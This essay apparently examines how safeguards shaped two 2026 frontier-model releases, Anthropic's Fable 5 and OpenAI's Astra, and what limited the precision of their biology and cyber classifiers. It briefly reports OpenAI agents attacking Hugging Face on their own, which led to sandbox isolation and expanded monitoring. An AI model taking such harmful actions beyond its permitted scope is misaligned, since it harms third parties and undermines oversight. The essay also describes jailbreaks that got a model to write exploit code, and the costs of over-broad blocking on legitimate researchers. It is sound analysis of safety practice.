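On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, and the public got Claude Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback".

In May 2025 Anthropic wanted to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses of its models in biology, TIME reported. By June 2026 it was no longer certain that narrow blocking was enough. It worried that well-funded attackers would use its models for risky biological research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without being trained for the task. Gene therapists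 need this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with most biology and chemistry requests sent to Opus 4.8, rather than first trying to separate the dangerous requests from the rest. It said it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It later estimated that waiting for finer safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8, but that average includes the many people who never ask about biology, and a biologist would have met a fallback with almost every biology question.

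Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, it announced a more precise biology classifier. By then the public had used Fable 5 with the broad rule for about 40 days, not counting the suspension.

The rewritten rules, which experts inside and outside the company had commented on, cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. People could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology much more freely, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

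Anthropic has described the 85 percent in two ways. In August it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by that much, while in September it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two could be nearly the same if most fallbacks came from everyday questions. Neither measures how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use research.

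### What held the biology classifier back

By Anthropic's account, research and testing limited how soon its safeguards could be ready. It says that tuning a classifier takes "time and iteration", and that making it resist jailbreaks takes further research and testing. It doesn't mention a shortage of experts.

The case does support the weaker claim that expert work makes a safeguard more precise. Experts reviewed the rules that allowed more harmless questions, and the Anthropic biology job reposted by Index Ventures includes keeping false positives low for legitimate researchers. But the rewrite took "several weeks", and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether engineers spent two days or a month of that time waiting for the experts.

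Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, however many biologists were available. At launch, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to help identify false positives. It hasn't said whether it used this data to revise the biology classifier. If it did, it needed to see real users' questions before it could make the classifier as precise as it was in August.

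Some professional work remains blocked because the text of a request can't show who is asking, so Anthropic is verifying users. In June it said some biomedical researchers could join an access programme "in the coming weeks". By 1 September, 12 weeks after the launch, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and expected to open enrolment to more scientists soon. Researchers could later apply through the same programme for access to a newer model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. So Fable 5 was in practice released late for most professional biologists, even though it launched on time.

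Verification may need some expert time too. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before it grants similar access. Someone who understands laboratories has to judge those controls, though compliance staff can probably check an applicant's identity and employer.

### Fable's cyber safeguards

Anthropic also deliberately blocked cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, by setting its classifiers to allow only requests that looked very clearly safe. It calls these blocked requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Engineers can widen the margin without asking an expert to judge each new case. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a technique that only slightly defeats the classifier may get the attacker only an answer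 to a harmless question.

Anthropic says this is what happened in June. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This led to the export controls. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In cybersecurity, a developer can sometimes measure uplift by running other models on the same problems, but a comparable dispute in biology would probably need a specialist to read the answers.

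Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier was ready before access returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the controls began. But it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic again accepted in exchange for an earlier release.

In July, Anthropic said it expected to keep blocking penetration testing and exploit development until it had "better controls to limit access to known good actors". Access for this work, like access for professional biology, depended on having a way to verify users.

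Cyber false positives fell 60 percent with Fable 5.1 in September, partly because Anthropic changed its rules to allow searches for vulnerabilities. If such searches had made up 40 of every 100 false positives, allowing them would have removed those 40 without making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Only the other 20 removed would reflect greater precision. Anthropic hasn't published the actual split.

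Developers can also reasonably allow more as time passes. In July, Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. As those models improve, there are fewer such vulnerabilities. A developer can then relax its rule without any new expert work, though somebody still has to track what the other models can do.

The remaining restrictions probably reduce performance on coding tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic reports that Fable scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 60.9 percent on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0. In tasks where the cyber safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 did the work instead. Some of the five-point gap may be chance, but Anthropic says these interventions probably lowered Fable's scores.

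### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a delayed release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and released the model 27 days later. It has not said when it originally planned to release Astra, so the length of the delay is unknown.

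After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, much of OpenAI's work in those weeks went into preventing its models from taking harmful actions on their own, rather than preventing misuse by customers. It isolated the systems in which models run code, restricted their access to the internet, and expanded automated monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "substantial engineering work" that was very costly and delayed the company's research. On 18 August, many tasks were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Hiring more experts to judge whether customers' requests were dangerous would not have sped up that work.

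OpenAI improved its protection against misuse partly through new training techniques. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, which is another way to use information about the user when the request itself is ambiguous.

OpenAI combined the later release with limited access and broad blocking. The general version can review code and write patches but refuses to create working demonstrations of exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers received the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The company expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it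 ultimately wanted and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Cyber experts' tests on a hardened browser and operating system helped OpenAI conclude that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. But OpenAI doesn't report waiting for these experts, and the delays it describes in detail were in engineering. So although Astra is strong evidence that unfinished safeguards can delay a model, it is only weak evidence that a shortage of domain experts does.

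### Releases with weak protection

A release with weak protection is the hardest outcome to identify, because the developer is unlikely to announce that the protection is weak and may not know it. Anthropic mentions in the Fable 5 launch post that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, has no safeguards that block cyber requests. But a model needs such safeguards only if it is dangerous enough, so their absence doesn't prove that Anthropic left work unfinished.

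Anthropic released Fable 5 after AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the launch without finding one. The company thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it tries to make the remaining ones require enough time and resources that it can catch attackers first. The safeguards were ready by that standard, but not by one that required a model this capable to withstand AISI's best attack.

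The release of GPT-5.5 is closer to a case of too little testing, because AISI could not confirm that the model's final cyber safeguards worked. A shortage of testers could leave the same gap, and the public would not notice it because the model would still be released on time.

### Comparing the constraints

These cases suggest several limits other than expert time. The table is an inference from what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed.

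| Possible constraint | Where it seems to have mattered | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | Fable 5's revised biology rules | Whether Anthropic had to wait for experts |
| Research and testing | Fable 5's classifiers, Astra's refusals | How much of this work needed domain experts |
| Training data | Fable 5's revised biology classifier | Whether updating the data took days or weeks |
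| Computing power | Astra's monitoring, which OpenAI says costs about 20 percent of the computing it monitors | Whether this delayed anything |
| Security engineering | Astra's development | How many days it added |
| Verifying users | Professional biology, exploit development | How much expert judgement it takes |
| Release date | Fable 5's broad biology rule | Whether commercial pressure set the date |

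Anthropic launched Fable 5 with overly broad safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity. It narrowed the biology safeguards first, in August, and the cyber safeguards in September. If a shortage of biologists had been the main reason for the broad blocking, the cyber safeguards should have been much more precise than the biology ones, because more people work in cybersecurity and software can do more of the testing. The broad blocking in both fields and the order of narrowing suggest a shared cause, such as the wish to release soon.

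The comparison isn't decisive. Cyber experts were also in demand in 2026 because AI models had found so many software flaws that needed checking. The August revision mostly unblocked everyday questions about health and biology, which are the easiest to recognise as harmless. The harder requests, where an expert's judgement would matter most, stayed blocked.

Commercial interests could have affected Anthropic's decisions in both directions. It was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion and wanted to start its own drug programmes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. An early launch brings in revenue, but a model that can't help biologists is hard to sell to drug companies. Anthropic said it launched early so that users would benefit sooner, and it hasn't said that investors or competitors influenced the date.

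### Who bears the cost of broad blocking

The best argument for broad blocking is that it protects the public before anyone has worked out which biology requests are safe. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases Anthropic found in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous biology between late 2025 and mid-2026. In May, a user linked to a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through a VPN.

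Anthropic did not claim to know what these researchers intended, and Business Standard noted that Anthropic's findings met some scepticism. With a broad rule, a developer doesn't have to decide such cases in the weeks before a launch. But the rule protects only the model it applies to, so someone who can't get an answer from the newest model can try an older one, as the user in the chikungunya case did.

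Legitimate users bear most of the burden. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that Fable 5 stopped in the middle of harmless work for some users. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Large companies can switch to another developer or negotiate special access more easily than small laboratories can. Access can also depend on location. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of American organisations could use it, so even a European vaccine laboratory with well-qualified scientists still had to use an Opus model for its virology.
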